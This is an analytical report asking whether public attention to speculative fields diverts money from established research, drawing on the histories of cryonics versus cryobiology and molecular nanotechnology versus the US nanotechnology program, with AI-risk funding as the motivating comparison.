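# Public attention to AI risk and the diversion of money from established research

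## The worry and how to test it

Scientists in established fields have long worried that publicity for a speculative field will draw money away from proven work. In this report, a speculative field is one whose central claims nobody had demonstrated when it first won public attention, whether or not they later proved true. Established research is work in a recognized discipline that could compete with such a field for money.

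Luke Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a report for the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described two fields that provoked this worry. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology in which tiny "assemblers" would build almost anything by bonding atoms together with great precision. Advocates of both promoted their ideas to the general public before they had done much technical work, and they received a good deal of media coverage. This angered scientists in the neighboring fields of cryobiology and chemistry. Many felt that ideas with no compelling science behind them were getting more attention than their own work, and some suspected that the coverage had brought the two fields substantial funding. Muehlhauser wrote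 that this suspicion was inaccurate. If he was right, scientists can resent a loss of funding that hasn't happened, so their complaints are poor evidence that money has been diverted.

He studied these fields because Open Philanthropy was about to spend heavily on research into the risks of advanced AI. He chose them partly because they resembled that research as his colleagues saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good sources existed. His colleague Holden Karnofsky described this view the same year in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A few organizations worked on the problem, few of their people had much experience in mainstream AI research, and Karnofsky thought the media coverage was inaccurate and sometimes exaggerated. He feared that more publicity could turn AI researchers against the whole subject, but they were less hostile than he had expected. His team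 asked 35 researchers to talk, seeking out likely critics, and 25 agreed. The team met fewer strong skeptics than it had feared, although a few prominent researchers it thought likely to be skeptical declined.

Muehlhauser was trying to explain why cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had stayed small, and he was "very uncertain" whether quarrels with neighboring fields had made any difference. Doubts about whether the ideas could work at all might be the whole explanation. He had studied another case, bioethics, fairly thoroughly, but he covered these two quickly, mostly without citing sources for particular impressions, and he warned that he was more likely to be mistaken about them. His account of how cryobiologists shut out cryonicists relies mostly on an article by a cryonicist. Sociologists call this kind of exclusion boundary work, meaning what scientists do to mark some people or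 claims as outside their science. His account of nanotechnology draws partly on private conversations with early advocates. He gave no budget figures to support the word "inaccurately", and he did not ask what cryobiology or chemistry would have received without the publicity. His claim is worth pursuing, but it needs to be checked against budgets.

AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe or human extinction. AI safety research is research meant to prevent such catastrophes, including tests of dangerous abilities and work on technical alignment, which means making AI systems do what their designers intend. Research on present harms deals with damage AI already does, such as bias, surveillance, fraud and harm to workers, and it is the established research most often thought to lose funding. Karnofsky drew a similar line in 2016. He gave misuse and accidents on a global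 scale priority over job losses from automation, partly because he thought job losses were less neglected. The line is blurred in places, since his list of useful technical work included making machine learning more transparent and more robust, which computer scientists also have everyday reasons to want.

### Four links from publicity to loss

The worry is that a speculative field gets attention, which wins it support among donors, officials or voters, and that this support brings in money, some of which established research would otherwise have received. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones happen. Wide coverage may bring a field mostly ridicule, its supporters may control no budget, and its donors may give money that would not have gone to any laboratory.

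Evidence for one link is therefore not evidence for the next, and much of the research that looks relevant covers only part of the chain. *Science as a Public Good* (2021), for instance, compares scientific fields by how much the news media, governments and patent holders use their papers. Fields that the news media use more also tend to have more funding per paper. Press coverage may bring in grants, but there are other possible explanations. The same study found that the public draws mostly on exceptionally high-impact science, so good work may attract both the coverage and the money. A well-funded field may also produce more for journalists to report. Even if coverage did cause the funding, the correlation is between a field's own coverage and its own funding, so it would not show whether attention to one field takes money from another.

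### A budget of 100

The last link is the hardest to test, as a hypothetical example shows. An agency with a budget of 100 gives 90 to established research and 10 to a speculative field, which then becomes famous. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| | Total | Recorded as established | Recorded as speculative | Established work actually paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
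| (a) The budget grows | 120 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| (b) Money moves within a fixed budget | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| (c) Researchers relabel existing work | 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 |

In (a) the established share drops from 90% to 75%, but established researchers have as much money as before. Anyone who quotes only shares will report a loss that didn't happen. In (b) established research does lose 10 units. In (c) researchers relabel ten units of established work in the fashionable field's terms. The accounts look the same as in (b), but the same people go on running the same experiments.

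Something close to (a) happened in US spending on climate change. Climate research is not a speculative field in the sense used here, but auditors have examined its accounts closely. GAO's *Climate Change* (2006), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, covers 1993 to 2004. Reported funding for climate science rose from $1.31 billion to $1.98 billion, but its share of all reported climate funding fell from 56% to 39% because reported spending on technology more than tripled. After inflation, the 51% rise in science funding was only 9%. Inflation would also make the unchanged 90 in the example buy a little less each year.

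Case (a) can still involve a loss to established research. Diversion, as defined here, happens when established research receives less money than it would have had without the attention to the other field, and last year's budget is only a rough guide to what it would have had. Suppose the extra 20 came from a donor who cared about the speculative field and would otherwise have given nothing to either kind of research. Then it is new money, and established research has lost nothing. Now suppose that legislators had already decided to raise the agency's budget to 120. Under the old 90–10 split, established research would have received 108. It gets 90, so it has lost 18, although nobody cut a grant. If the whole increase would have gone to established research, the loss is 20, twice the loss in (b).

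By the same reasoning, the speculative field may not be to blame in (b). The agency may have planned to cut established research to 80 and spend only 90 in total, then added 10 for the speculative field because of the publicity. Established researchers would see their budget fall as the speculative field's doubled, and would naturally but wrongly conclude that it had taken their money.

So the accounts alone do not show whether money was diverted. For each case, we need to know who paid and what else they would have done with the money, who received it, and what established research lost compared with what it would otherwise have had. Relabeling makes it harder than it sounds to tell who received the money.

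GAO's auditors ran into this problem with federal climate funding. The reported total rose by 116% between 1993 and 2004, or 55% after inflation, but the auditors could not tell how much of the growth was real. Budget officials had added accounts without explaining whether these paid for new programs or for old ones counted for the first time. They had also widened some definitions without explaining how. GAO's *Climate Change* (2018) examined six agencies that accounted for most of the reported money. Of 533 programs counted as climate funding, only 18 had climate change as their primary purpose, and those 18 received about 6% of the six agencies' reported total. The rest went to programs that also had other aims, including nuclear energy research. Treating the full total as money lost to other research would therefore greatly overstate the loss.

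In those cases officials did the counting, but researchers can change the labels too, and they drop a label when its subject falls out of favor. An analysis by the news outlet Grist, republished by Government Executive (2026), found that US National Science Foundation grants mentioning "climate change" in their titles or abstracts fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025. Part of the fall was real, because the agency had approved fewer climate grants under President Trump. But mentions of "extreme weather" rose over the same period, a sign that some applicants had kept their projects and changed the wording. A keyword count mixes the two effects, and any count of grants that mention "nanotechnology" or "AI safety" can have the same problem.

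### Losing researchers and losing reputation

A field can also lose people, including its most promising students, while it keeps its money. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020) gives some reason to think that attention can have this effect. Topics that win scientific prizes grow unusually fast compared with similar topics that do not. To test whether money explained the growth, the study matched 2,853 prizewinning topics funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, with topics that had won no prize. Funding was uncorrelated with the extraordinary growth. However, a prize is a mark of esteem from other scientists, and a magazine cover may not attract researchers as strongly.

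Scientists who already have a specialty are hard to draw into a new one. Kyle Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, studied NIH competitions that set aside roughly $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners did shift toward the topic, but the effect faded after four to five years. From scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter, he also estimated that they would have to expect about $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides, to change their work by 30%. A speculative field with a few small grants to offer is therefore unlikely to draw many scientists away from neighboring fields. Newcomers have no earlier line of work to give up, which may be how a topic can grow quickly without extra money. However, *The Elasticity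 of Science* (Myers 2020), the published version of the research, reports that more productive scientists appear to pursue the targeted grants, so an established field that lost few people might still lose some of its best.

Taint is a separate danger, in which established research is harmed because funders or the public associate it with a distrusted or feared field. Both diversion and taint can leave an established field poorer. Money lost to diversion should turn up in the speculative field's accounts, but money lost to taint need not, and both fields may shrink together. A field that suffers from diversion needs a larger share of the budget, while one that suffers from taint may gain more by distancing itself from the distrusted field. This helps explain why scientists would bother with boundary work against a rival that has hardly any money.

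The best measurements of something like taint come from scandals inside science. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) examined more than 1,100 retracted biomedical papers. They compared about 60,000 unretracted articles on closely related subjects with 110,000 control articles from the same journals and years. After a retraction, the related articles lost about 6% of their citations relative to the controls, and the gap widened over time. NIH funding also fell in the fields around papers retracted for fraud or serious error, and it fell more sharply than the number of new papers.

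Some of that decline may be sensible. If a retraction reveals that a line of research leads nowhere, scientists and funders ought to leave it. Azoulay and his colleagues could not fully separate this kind of learning from stigma, but two of their results suggest that stigma played a part. Related articles lost 7.8% of their citations when the retracted paper involved deliberate deception, but on average none when there was no sign of it. And academic scientists cited the related work less often, while scientists at companies, who presumably care less about their standing among professors, cited it about as often as before.

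These percentages do not apply to cryonics or AI risk, because a retraction is a documented failure within a discipline, whereas a speculative field is usually outside the discipline it embarrasses. The study shows that research can lose grants after a failure in related work, even when the researchers had no part in it. A cryobiologist could therefore have had reason to fear for his own funding even if he was quite wrong about how much money cryonics was getting.

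## Cryonics and cryobiology, 1964 to 2018

Cryobiology is the study of life at low temperatures. Clinics use its methods to store eggs and embryos for fertility treatment and to preserve stem cells from umbilical cord blood, as the Oxford Cryobiology Group's *Unravelling the secrets of life in the frozen state* explains. The main obstacle is ice. If a cell cools slowly, ice forms outside it first and draws water out, so the cell dries out but does not freeze inside. If it cools too fast for the water to escape, ice forms inside. The fastest safe rate for avoiding ice inside the cell varies widely. *Cold War* (Mike Darwin, 1991), citing a review by the cryobiologist Peter Mazur, puts it at about 3°C a minute for a mouse or human embryo and more than 1,000°C a minute for a red blood cell. An organ contains many kinds of cell, so a procedure that suits some of them can ruin others.

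Cryonicists preserve whole people, or only their heads, after legal death. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen defended the practice in *The case for cryonics* (2015), but even he called it speculative and saw only a small chance that it was technically feasible. He based that chance partly on repairs that future nanorobots might make. Cryobiologists have to thaw tissue and show that it still works, but cryonicists leave thawing and repair to later generations, so no experiment today can show that a frozen person will one day revive.

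Darwin's history is the fullest account of how cryonicists and cryobiologists fell out, but he took part in the dispute. He worked at Alcor, a US cryonics organization, called himself one of the "generals" in a war, and warned readers of his prejudices. Several of his most serious stories come from people he does not name. But he also quotes letters, minutes and bylaws, some of which insiders at the Society for Cryobiology had leaked to cryonicists. These documents are better evidence than his explanations of them.

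### Grants from cryonics groups

Robert Ettinger's book *The Prospect of Immortality* introduced cryonics to a wide public in 1964. The Society for Cryobiology began bringing together biologists, doctors and physical scientists who studied the effects of cold in the same year, according to its *About the Society*. A press article in Cryonics Archive's *Larry Johnson Case New York Supreme Court Exhibits* describes a Michigan woman who saw Ettinger on *The Mike Douglas Show* in the late 1960s. Her husband tracked Ettinger down for an interview and then arranged for his own preservation.

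Evan Cooper founded the first cryonics organization in 1963, and it grew slowly over its first two years, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. By 2017, Muehlhauser wrote, cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people.

Some cryobiologists were friendly to cryonics at first. Armand Karow took a grant from the Cryonics Society of New York, listed the society as a supporter of his research on freezing rat hearts, and wrote a column for its newsletter. John Baust, who later became president of the Society for Cryobiology, accepted money in the late 1960s from two Texas millionaires who wanted to support research related to cryonics. In July 1968 the New York group had to freeze its first patient with almost no warning and telephoned Arthur Rowe, who gave practical advice. Rowe later became editor of the journal *Cryobiology* and a stern critic of cryonics, known for comparing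 the revival of a frozen person to turning "hamburger back into a cow". In March 1969 five cryobiologists still sat on the scientific advisory council of the Cryonics Societies of America.

Darwin gives no amounts for these grants, and they were probably small. But they are the only research money he records passing between the two fields, and it went from cryonics to cryobiology.

By early 1970, he writes, colleagues in the Society had pressed every cryobiologist on the council to resign. They rebuked Karow for listing the New York group as a funder. Karow told Darwin that his link with cryonics had lost him a place on the editorial board of *Cryobiology*, and that he had learned his lesson. A cryobiologist offered such a grant now had to consider whether taking it would hurt his standing with the people who reviewed his papers.

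Cryonics groups could not offer enough to make up for that. In 1974 the cryobiologist Jerome Sherman sent Ettinger a proposal to test and improve the methods then used to preserve people. Ettinger's group turned it down for lack of money. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* describes early organizations run by amateurs with little money, which relied on relatives to keep paying for refrigeration. Families usually stopped paying after a year or two.

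Grant Shoffstall's *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (2016), a sociologist's history of cryonics from 1962 to 1979, recounts the collapse of the New York group in 1974. It also describes the discovery five years later of nine thawed, decomposed bodies that the Cryonics Society of California had abandoned in a crypt at Chatsworth, California. Shoffstall was an outsider to cryonics, although he depended on cryonicists' archives, including Darwin's. He considers Chatsworth the most significant event in the history of the practice, but Darwin's explanation of why cryobiologists turned hostile omits it.

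### The 1982 bylaw

In April 1980 the cryobiologist Maxim Persidsky wrote to California's Board of Funeral Directors and Embalmers, urging it to investigate cryonics organizations and stop their activities. Darwin presents the letter as an attempt to destroy cryonics on scientific grounds that were already out of date. He may be right about the science, but investigators had reason to look into the industry regardless, because it had left bodies to rot in California a year earlier.

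Darwin thought he might have set off the formal break. At the Society's meeting in St. Louis in June 1981, Sherman invited him to give an unscheduled talk, and he showed about 15 people slides showing how cryonicists prepared a body. A cryobiologist sympathetic to cryonics later told him that rumors of pictures of severed heads had spread, and that the Society's officers were alarmed at how a reporter might have covered the talk. That October the Society refused membership to a research group because of its links with cryonics.

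The Society's leaders had begun drafting a public statement the month before. *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics*, by the blogger ciphergoth, collects the drafts from Alcor's website. The September 1981 version defended research on freezing organs and even whole animals as legitimate science. It objected to freezing the dead because nobody could learn anything from it, and said that taking "many tens of thousands of dollars" from people on the implied promise of revival was close to fraud. David Pegg, a British specialist in preserving organs, rewrote the statement in March 1982. He called the chance of revival "infinitesimally low" and said that selling the service was, at worst, fraud. Darwin then threatened to sue, and the Society dropped the word "fraud". The final statement called freezing a dead body "an act of faith, not science".

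The Society's president, Harold Meryman, tried to pass the accompanying bylaws at a business meeting in July 1982 without a quorum. Jerry Leaf, a cryonicist and Society member, objected and forced a postal ballot. About 46% of the roughly 395 members voted, and 92% of those voters approved the bylaws. One clause let the board refuse, suspend or expel anyone who practiced or promoted "freezing deceased persons in anticipation of their reanimation". The same clause appears in the Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995), which confirms its wording independently of Darwin's account.

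### Where the Society drew the line

Cryonicists borrowed techniques from cryobiology, and the public often confused the two fields. Darwin says that people curious about cryonics frequently contacted the Society or its members first. This confusion gave cryobiologists a reason for boundary work, because people who could not tell the fields apart might judge cryobiology by cryonics. *Cryonics in the Cradle of Technocivilization*, a post on CASTAC's anthropology blog, uses the bylaw as an example of "boundary maintenance", its term for boundary work.

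In 1985 the Society's board told the journal's editor not to publish the abstracts of two pieces of research that cryonicists had presented at the Society's annual meeting in Madison, Wisconsin. The research was on deeply cooling dogs and replacing their blood, not on freezing the dead. Ten board members voted in favor and one abstained, and the reason given in the minutes that Darwin quotes was harm to the Society. The researchers agreed to let the work appear without naming their institutions or funders, but the abstracts still did not appear. James Southard, by then the Society's vice president, said on television in 1989 that peer reviewers had found the research wanting, but the minutes contain no such finding.

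Less than a year after the Madison meeting, Peter Mazur, a director of the Society, asked its lawyer how to keep "body-freezers" out without being sued. The obituary *In memoriam Peter Mazur* (2016) calls him one of the great pioneers of cryobiology. Mazur explained that the hardest cases were publicly known cryonicists who did scientifically adequate research but also published what he considered pseudoscience. He was not very worried about scientists who believed in cryonics privately but otherwise worked as normal cryobiologists. He doubted that the cryonicists' approach had any scientific validity, but he would tolerate the belief as long as nobody outside knew that a cryobiologist held it.

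The clause stayed in the bylaws for 35 years. R. Michael Perry reported in the magazine *Cryonics* (2018) that in January 2018 the Society had announced new bylaws, in a file dated December 20, 2017, that no longer mentioned freezing the dead. The board can still expel a member for "misrepresenting the science of cryobiology", which could presumably apply to a cryonicist. In September 2018 the Society issued a position statement that kept much of the 1982 wording but now called preservation after death "an act of speculation or hope, not science", and placed it outside the Society's purview.

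### What cryobiologists feared

Mazur's letter is the best evidence of the Society's motives, since he was writing in confidence to a lawyer. He feared that cryonicists' membership and publications would have "a highly detrimental effect on a legitimate field of science" and on the careers of people in it. Some younger members had talked of leaving, and he thought that good scientists might decline to join. He mentioned press coverage and the fees that cryonicists charged their clients, but not grants going to cryonics. Such grants do not appear in the policy statement or any of its drafts either, where the only money at issue belonged to the clients.

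Darwin also writes that in 1981 a supervisor who was an officer of the Society threatened to dismiss a well-known organ preservation researcher if he kept up his quiet association with cryonics. The supervisor warned that if the association became public, the researcher would never again get grants from the NIH or other usual sources. Darwin names neither man. If the story is accurate, the supervisor expected funders to punish a cryobiologist for being close to cryonics, which is taint, but did not suggest that they would prefer to fund cryonics.

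The Society's fear of being tainted by cryonics is much better documented than any resulting loss of money. Darwin names no cryobiologist who lost a government grant because of cryonics, and the warning of punishment was only one man's prediction. The penalties he does describe, such as the lost place on an editorial board and the rejected abstracts, came from other cryobiologists. Funders may well have been put off without recording the reason, as they apparently were in the fields around retracted papers.

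There is also secondhand evidence of envy over publicity. Darwin reports that after the two appeared opposite each other on British television in 1989, Pegg complained to a BBC presenter that the media ignored his "valuable, serious work" in favor of "the macabre lunacy of the cadaver freezers". Darwin agreed that cryonics attracted constant coverage and that cryobiologists got little. This could have cost Pegg money if coverage would have persuaded the public or officials to back organ preservation, but in Darwin's account Pegg did not claim that it had.

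Southard came closest to raising the worry about funding. Arguing with cryonicists on the "Larry King Show" in July 1989, in an exchange that Darwin prints, he said that medicine had many unsolved problems and "that's where the money should go". He did not claim that cryonics had already taken money from medicine, and he told Darwin that he had no complaint about people being frozen.

Meryman's attitude is harder to explain as a fear of losing funds. In 1978 Charles Tandy, a cryonics supporter, proposed a national institute of low temperature biology whose stated goal would be human suspended animation. The institute might have brought cryobiologists a good deal of new money, but Meryman replied that it was unjustified and that he found its goal "deeply disturbing".

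Muehlhauser cites no source where he claims that some scientists suspected cryonics was winning substantial funding. He lists five works on cryonics in his bibliography and recommends Darwin's chapter above the rest, but Darwin mentions no cryobiologist who believed this. The claim may come from one of the other works, such as Bronwyn Parry's *Technologies of immortality* (2004), a study of the "uneasy relationship" between cryonics and the technology of cold storage. It may also fit the chemists in his other case better than the cryobiologists.

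His view that the suspicion was wrong, if anyone held it, was better supported. Nobody appears to have published total research spending for either field, so their budgets cannot be compared directly, but the income from cryonics can be roughly estimated. If each of the 250 or so people preserved by 2017 had paid $100,000, cryonics organizations would have received $25 million over half a century, and they had to pay for storage out of it. The clients were buying a chance of survival for themselves or a relative, and there is little reason to think they would otherwise have paid for research on kidneys.

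### The end of David Pegg's unit

Pegg is the only clear case in this history of a cryobiologist losing public funding. Darwin wrote in 1991 that Britain's Medical Research Council had declined to keep funding Pegg's laboratory. He blamed Pegg, saying that in nearly 15 years Pegg had made no significant progress toward preserving whole organs by freezing and no longer inspired anyone to pay for the attempt.

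Other records put the end of the group slightly later. The University of York's *Professor David Pegg* lists Pegg as head of the Council's Medical Cryobiology Group from 1978 to 1992, and as director of a cryobiology unit at York from 1993. Cold Facts' *In Memoriam David Pegg* (2019) also has him at the Council until 1992, after which he set up a tissue bank in Cambridge. The Council may have made its decision in 1991 and let the group continue for some months. Either way, Pegg quickly found somewhere else to do his research, though York's dates don't show whether he had as much money there.

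Darwin's verdict on the science is too harsh if it covers everything Pegg did. The Society for Cryobiology's *David E. Pegg* credits him with better preservation of bone marrow for transplants, improved solutions for storing kidneys and work on how freezing injures cells. Darwin's criticism has some merit when applied to the narrower goal of freezing a whole organ and restoring its function. In a 1981 draft, the Society had acknowledged that nobody had a confirmed success with an intact animal organ, and a funder might reasonably lose patience after another decade.

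Still, Darwin cites no document from the Council, and he disliked Pegg's position on cryonics. His explanation is plausible but unproven. Even he does not suggest that the Council moved the money to cryonics, or that it closed the unit because cryonics had embarrassed it. Nothing in these records connects cryonics to the closure, though a cryobiologist who saw cryonics on television and his own laboratory closing might have done so.

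### Money that cryobiology may have missed

Darwin argued instead that cryobiologists had made their own field poorer by driving away its most enthusiastic supporters. Patients with spinal cord injuries had raised money for research that most doctors thought hopeless, and the scientists had gladly taken it. If cryobiologists had welcomed cryonicists' support in the same way, he wrote, they would have had more money, more people to lobby for organ preservation and more young recruits. He thought the losses had grown in recent years, as some extremely rich people took an interest in cryonics.

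By the test used in this report, such gifts would have been new money, since the donors cared about cryonics and had no evident plans to support other research on cold. The early grants to Karow and Baust show that some cryobiologists would have accepted them. But Sherman's proposal counts against Darwin in the case of the 1970s, because a willing scientist applied and the cryonicists could not pay. Ettinger and another early leader, Saul Kent, told Darwin that cryobiologists would have supported cryonics, or at least kept quiet, if it had grown rich enough to fund their research. On that view, cryonics was so unwelcome because it embarrassed cryobiologists and had no money to offer them in return.

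Darwin's argument is stronger for later decades. Cryonics (2015) describes several laboratories supported by the Life Extension Foundation, a private funder. One company in Oregon worked on preserving the brain, and another studied how to cool patients rapidly and limit the damage when blood stops flowing. The foundation also paid for research unrelated to cryonics. It is the kind of donor Darwin had in mind, and some of its money might have gone to university cryobiologists had they wanted it, though the magazine gives no sums. They would have had to weigh that money against any grants they lost through association with cryonics, and there are no figures for either amount.

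The effect on recruitment is also hard to judge. Mazur feared that admitting cryonicists would drive scientists away, while Darwin thought that excluding them had done so. The Society had about 395 members at the time of the 1982 vote and, by Darwin's rough count, about 300 in 1991. The decline could fit Darwin's theory, but it could equally reflect the slow progress on organs that he also complained about.

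Some research close to cryonics has found conventional funders. CASTAC describes well-funded work at the University of Pennsylvania and other large centers on cooling patients to protect the brain, which researchers there have called "suspended animation". The researchers treat living patients and can measure within days whether the cooling helped, so a medical funder can judge the work without taking a view on whether the dead will ever be revived.

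## Molecular nanotechnology and the US nanotechnology program

Some defenders of cryonics hope that nanorobots will one day repair the people it preserves, and K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made such machines famous, had close ties to the movement. He also popularized the word "nanotechnology", and research under that name attracted far more money than cryonics ever did. Within twenty years of his first book, the US government was spending about $1 billion a year on it. The money went to chemists, physicists and materials scientists, many of whom distrusted Drexler. Some popular histories of the field leave him out. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, the physicist Richard Jones (2011) called this omission "a serious mistake", although he had argued against parts of Drexler's vision himself.

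### Drexler's factories

Drexler introduced his "assemblers" to a wide public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Baum (2003), in the *Chemical & Engineering News* article *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, summarized Drexler's vision as one of machines that would cause no pollution, extend life enormously and open the solar system to settlers. Drexler also warned that machines able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth.

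Drexler proposed using machinery to bring reacting molecules together. Ordinarily, chemists mix huge numbers of molecules, usually in a liquid, and rely on random thermal motion to make them collide. They choose ingredients and conditions so that most collisions give the right product. In Drexler's scheme, tiny conveyors would carry reactive molecules to mechanical arms, and each arm would press its molecule against the growing product at a chosen spot and angle. To add carbon, for example, an arm would push a small carbon-bearing group into a strained double bond, twist it by 90 degrees to break one of the bonds holding it to the tool, and pull to break the other.

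Drexler called this mechanosynthesis. He argued that most unwanted reactions would never start, because molecules would meet only where the machinery put them. An arm could then perform millions of steps a second as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1. Small devices would pass the parts they made to larger ones, up to a desktop factory that could make finished goods, including more factories. Because a part a million times smaller can move a million times as often, he expected each kilogram of machinery to produce a million times as much.

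By 2003 he was stressing that these factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". He had also started to call the goal "molecular manufacturing", because other scientists were using "nanotechnology" for very different work.

Federal agencies define nanotechnology mainly by size. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review Congress ordered, gives their definition as research at about 1 to 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter), on structures with new properties that come from their small size, and with some control over matter at the atomic scale. Quantum dots, which are specks of semiconductor whose color depends on their size, fit this definition easily, and chemists can make them in bulk without an assembler. Much of the field relies on self-assembly, in which molecules settle into a stable pattern without a machine to place them. Scientists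 already had quantum dots and carbon nanotubes when the large budgets arrived, but nobody had built an assembler.

### From $6 million to $1 billion

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative began under President Bill Clinton, who announced it at Caltech on January 21, 2000. Muehlhauser's report incorrectly dates it to 2003, under George W. Bush. Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser, and Thomas Kalil, one of his economic advisers, both pressed for the program in the White House and describe its creation in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2005). In December 2003, Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which gave the existing Initiative a basis in law. Lane and Kalil wrote that the Act's main practical effect in its first year or so had been to add reviews and reporting requirements.

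According to Bennett and Sarewitz's *Too Little, Too Late?* (2005), the National Science Foundation opened its first program devoted to nanoscale research in 1991, with about $6 million. In 1996, officials from several agencies began meeting to compare their efforts, and in March 1999 a government working group proposed a half-billion-dollar initiative.

| Fiscal year | Federal money | What the figure covers | Source |
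|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | About $6 million | One National Science Foundation program | Bennett and Sarewitz |
| 2000 | $270 million | All agencies, before the Initiative | Lane and Kalil |
| 2001 | $422 million | Provided by Congress; Clinton had requested $495 million | Lane and Kalil |
| 2004 | $961 million | All agencies | Bennett and Sarewitz |
| 2005 | About $1.1 billion | Eleven agencies | National Research Council |
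| 2006 | $1.054 billion | Agencies' plans | National Research Council |
| 2007 | $1.277 billion | President's request | National Research Council |

The 1991 figure covers a single program, while the later ones add up everything the agencies reported as nanotechnology, so it would be misleading to say that spending grew 160-fold between 1991 and 2004. The Initiative has no research budget of its own. It coordinates agencies that pay for research out of theirs, so the $270 million for 2000 was money they were already spending on nanoscale work. The total more than tripled from 2000 to 2004 and then leveled off. The amount planned for 2006 was just under 2% of the $57 billion that the federal government put into basic and applied research.

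### The exchange with Smalley

The dispute over assemblers peaked in December 2003, when *Chemical & Engineering News* printed four letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University and a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology program, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his "own journey in nanotechnology", but he had come to believe that assemblers were impossible.

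Two years earlier, in *Scientific American*, Smalley had objected that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, position reactive molecules without them, and nothing needs to hold each atom in a molecule because it stays bonded to its neighbors.

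Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes. An assembler that worked as they do would need liquid water, he wrote, and so could not make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry. If it worked without water, he argued, Drexler had to explain a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would use mechanical positioning instead. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does produce a reaction, but usually not the intended one, and he expected the list of reactions that would work reliably to be "very, very short".

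The two men disagreed about how much control a chemist gains by holding molecules in place. Smalley thought that a tool also had to guide the surrounding atoms through the reaction, much as an enzyme does. Drexler thought that well-chosen molecules, held in the right positions, would make this unnecessary. Neither man's letters included an experiment that could settle the matter. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the same review, describes a few relevant experiments. One group had used the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope, which can image and move single atoms, to bring about every step of a simple organic reaction. Scientists in Australia had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. These results show that chemists can direct some reactions at a chosen spot. But the work was slow and very difficult, and a handful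 of successes is also what one would expect from Smalley's short list.

Chemists have since built molecular machines that help make polymers and other products. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020) notes that such machines were practically still at the proof-of-concept stage, a long way from a desktop factory.

Drexler wrote in his opening letter that Smalley apparently feared Drexler's warnings would "hinder funding of current research", and he quoted Smalley's plea that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology. Drexler thought the fear was misplaced. He had always argued that the dangers made vigorous research by the United States and its allies more urgent.

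Smalley did not directly answer the point about funding. He ended by telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children," and described a visit to schools near Houston where students had written essays about nanotechnology. Of the 30 best essays, nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them.

Drexler had a reason to attribute a selfish motive to his critic, Smalley, but Baum, who introduced the exchange, also reported that Smalley thought speculation about dangers threatened public support for the field. Smalley feared harm by association, as in cryobiology: frightened voters might turn against research that had nothing to do with assemblers. He did not accuse Drexler of taking chemists' grants.

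Jones likewise thought public fears gave mainstream scientists a strong motive to call Drexler's vision impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz suggested another motive, which they admitted was speculation. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* magazine that scientists should give up research that might lead to uncontrollable self-replicating machines. In their view, anyone who accepted that such machines were possible would have to take Joy's proposal seriously. Scientists found abandoning research unthinkable, so they had an incentive to insist that the machines could not exist.

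Federal spending totals show no obvious loss to the field from this alarm. Joy's essay appeared a few months after Clinton's announcement, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a nanotechnology disaster, became a bestseller in 2002. Federal spending more than tripled over the same period. Lane and Kalil remembered "very little opposition" and named Joy as the exception. Budgets might have grown faster without the scare, but these two advocates, who complained at length about flat funding in 2005, did not blame public fear for it.

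The alarm also brought little money for studying social consequences. Bennett and Sarewitz estimated that the National Science Foundation spent about $10 million on the social implications of nanotechnology in the Initiative's first four years, less than 0.4% of the $2.7 billion that all agencies spent on the field. The plans for 2006 included $82 million for a broader category that also covered health and environmental risks.

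### Who counted as a nanotechnologist

The exchange became famous partly because of how *Chemical & Engineering News* presented it. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, analyzed it as boundary work by Drexler, Smalley and the magazine. They call such magazines "para-scientific" media, meaning publications closely linked to scientific journals that also address readers outside a specialty. In their view, the magazine recruited the two men into a larger effort to reduce many uncertainties about nanotechnology to two opposed positions. Readers could easily conclude that scientists had to be either for or against assemblers.

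Kaplan and Radin argue that decisions about whose work counts as nanotechnology affect funding and legislation, and that the controversy influenced policy and research agendas. The letters appeared on December 1, 2003, two days before the Act became law and after federal spending had already been rising for three years. They came too late to explain the Initiative's creation or the text of the Act, though they could have influenced later decisions about what the Initiative would support.

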